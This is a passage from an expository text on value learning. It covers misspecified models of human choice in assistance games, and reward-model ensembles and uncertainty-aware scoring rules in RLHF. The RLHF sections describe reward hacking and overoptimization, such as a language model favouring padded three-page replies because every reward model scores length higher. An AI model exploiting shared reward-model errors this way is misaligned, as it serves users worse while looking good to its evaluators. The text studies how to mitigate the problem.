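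The two nearly rational models, one of which approximated the formula for noisy choice, built much too fast. After five minutes they had finished about 96% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. A model that only copied people had finished 17%, because its small errors accumulated. The best combined model reached 44%. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with all eight models, the assistants that had trained with the nearly rational ones did worst.

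A model of a person can also fail because it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

The formula for noisy choice shows how large this error can be. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she cares about quantity or packaging. Under each hypothesis, the better packet is worth 2 more than the other, and β is 1. If she saw both packets, her choice favours packaging by a factor of about 7.4, so the robot becomes 88% sure that she cares about packaging. If she saw only one packet, the correct factor is 1, and the robot should have stayed at even odds.

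Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulated grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. They compared this robot's behaviour with that of a robot given the real options, and sorted the errors into five classes by how the two sets differed. They left out cases where the person chose a route missing from the robot's set, since the robot could then detect that its model was wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

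The median loss was zero in all five classes because the error was usually too small to change the robot's route. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed the person had too few options, and underconfident when it assumed too many. Freedman and colleagues prove that these two errors cancel out on average if they are equally common and the person would choose the same route from either set of options.

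The exceptions were severe. In one class, the robot's list includes the best route, but the person can't take it, and she has other options that the robot doesn't know about. The route she chooses may then be the worst one on the robot's list. The robot assumes that she chose it because it was good, so it learns roughly the opposite of what she values. Some losses in this class were about ten times as large as the largest loss in the most similar classes.

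An ordinary misunderstanding can also lead a robot to infer the wrong values. In another grid, the person assumed that a demonstration had to end at the goal, because that is what "goal" meant to her. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed she had also considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. When she demonstrated a long route through lava to the goal, the robot inferred that she had rejected the safe route. Its later behaviour earned 0.67 points less than it would have after a correct inference.

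All of these people except the *Minecraft* builders were simulated, and *Human irrationality* explains why that is hard to avoid. Researchers could ask real people to do a task and say what they wanted from it. But to use those statements as the correct answers, they would have to assume that the biases they are studying don't affect the statements.

Its own experiments used simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about random events. In one set, each world had ten states and 64 possible reward functions, which is few enough for exact Bayesian updating, so approximation error could not explain the results. When the robot treated a biased person's errors as random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. The prior is a weak baseline, since it gives the true function a probability of only about 1.6% if all 64 start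 out equally probable. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed noise.

Hadfield-Menell found in his thesis that teaching is fragile for a similar reason. He studied a robot that helps a person choose among options such as slot machines, when the person doesn't yet know which machine pays best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person uses her choices purely as a code for what she has seen so far, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot reads the code differently. The human's gain in the paperclip example has the same weakness, because it depends on the robot knowing how she will behave.

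More recent work tries to relax these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most earlier models treat a person's behaviour as fixed, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses no explicit model of the person. It trains a system to predict the reward function behind a person's behaviour, using examples that include both. The system's accuracy improves smoothly with more data, but somebody has to supply the correct reward functions for the training examples, as in the calibration tasks for β.

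### Several reward models instead of one

In language models, the most common way to represent uncertainty about the objective is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same replies. The members usually learn from the same human judgements but start training from different random numbers, so they tend to give similar scores to replies like those they were trained on and different scores to unusual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used these differences to lower the scores of unusual replies.

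*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) identifies three main rules for combining scores from several reward models. The first takes the mean score, the second takes the lowest, and the third takes the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose five reward models score three replies to a question, and the multiple is 0.2.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.2 × variance |
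|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 6, 7, 5, 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Bizarre | 12, 11, 3, 2, 12 | 8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary but padded to three pages | 9, 9, 10, 8, 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.9 |

If only the first two replies are available, the mean picks the bizarre one and the two cautious rules pick the ordinary one. The earlier argument for pessimism about plans unlike anything in the evidence applies here too. When the padded reply is also available, all three rules pick it, because all five models have learned to score longer replies higher.

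To measure whether such rules help, researchers need a stand-in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model as the true utility, and a smaller model learned from it. As a language model optimised against the smaller model, its gold score rose at first and then fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises the early experiments with ensembles as showing that cautious rules can substantially reduce this decline, especially when some of the human judgements in the training data are wrong.

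*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both for training a language model and for choosing among finished replies. It found that optimising against one reward model did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data, so much of the apparent improvement was specific to one model. Ensembles reduced this problem and did better than single models. They worked best when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text), and less well when only the final training differed. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because all their members shared some errors.

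A simple calculation shows why shared errors are so awkward. Suppose each of *n* reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean score's error}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)\qquad\text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If five models have independent errors, the error of their mean has variance 0.2σ² and their disagreement is σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 0.92σ² and the disagreement falls to 0.1σ². A rule that penalises disagreement therefore penalises the correlated ensemble less, even though that ensemble is much less accurate. Adding more correlated models hardly helps, since the variance can't fall below 0.9σ².

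### From ensembles to distributions

Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one large network with several small output layers, and ensembles that differ only in small add-on modules. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. The resulting model scores unfamiliar replies more reliably, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

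A Bayesian reward model gives each reply a probability distribution over scores. One way to approximate this distribution is to switch off random parts of the network, score the reply again and see how much the score changes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty by using ensembles or prompting a language model, and uses these estimates when training the system that writes the replies.

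*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues that once a reward model gives a distribution, a single principle can replace the separate rules. One of the two principles it considers is a form of robustness. It imagines an opponent who can change the distribution to make a reply look worse, but pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The standard formula for the resulting score is

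$$r_{\text{robust}}=-\tau\ln E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

where *r* is the uncertain score and τ sets the size of the penalty. If τ is very large, the opponent can do almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. If τ is close to zero, it gives the lowest possible score. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance *s*², it gives μ − *s*²/(2τ), which is the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance. The three rules are therefore degrees of the same caution. The formula does not say how large τ should be, and it relies on the distribution being right. If the reward model is confident that the padded reply deserves a 9, the formula leaves it at about 9.

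The findings of 2023 have held up. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that ensembles cannot eliminate the problem without additional information about replies unlike those in the training data. In August 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* repeated that even separately pretrained ensemble members share some failures, and treated the question of when averaging helps at all as still worth studying. Better ways to combine the scores can't fix an error that they all contain.

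The usual training method also penalises a language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The penalty limits optimisation directly, as a quantilizer does, and applies whether or not the reward models agree. When it is used with an ensemble, a good result can't be attributed to the ensemble alone.

An ensemble is also much simpler than a value learner. Its members are a few similar guesses at one scoring function, and their differences may not reflect the range of things people might value. The rule for combining them usually stays fixed once training begins, so the language model is still optimising a single reward function, though a more conservative one than most. The model gains nothing by asking questions, because the answers would not change how it is scored.

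### An experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments gave a capable agent a broad prior over values and let it act outside the conditions of its training. The lava robot met something new, but it only planned routes on a small grid, and its hypotheses were all weighted sums of at most a few dozen features. AssistanceZero had an enormous pool of goals, but it built houses much like those it had trained on. Language models are far more capable than either, and optimisation pushes their replies away from those the reward models were trained on, but an ensemble of reward models is a poor substitute for a broad prior.

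The agents also had few ways to influence what people told them. The agent that avoided its parents' answers had one, but its world was a grid of only twelve squares. In the *Minecraft* game, the assistant could not hide blocks from the builder or change the blueprint.

Researchers could run part of the missing experiment with existing methods. They could ask *Minecraft* players for something that depends on more than the arrangement of blocks, such as a house in which a particular friend would easily find her way around. The assistant's pool would still contain only blueprints, so the true goal would be outside it. They could then give the assistant more and more computing power for planning and see whether the friend finds the houses easier or harder to use. She would have to walk through each house herself, because a player judging it from outside would be in the same position as the rater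 in the doorway of the village hall.
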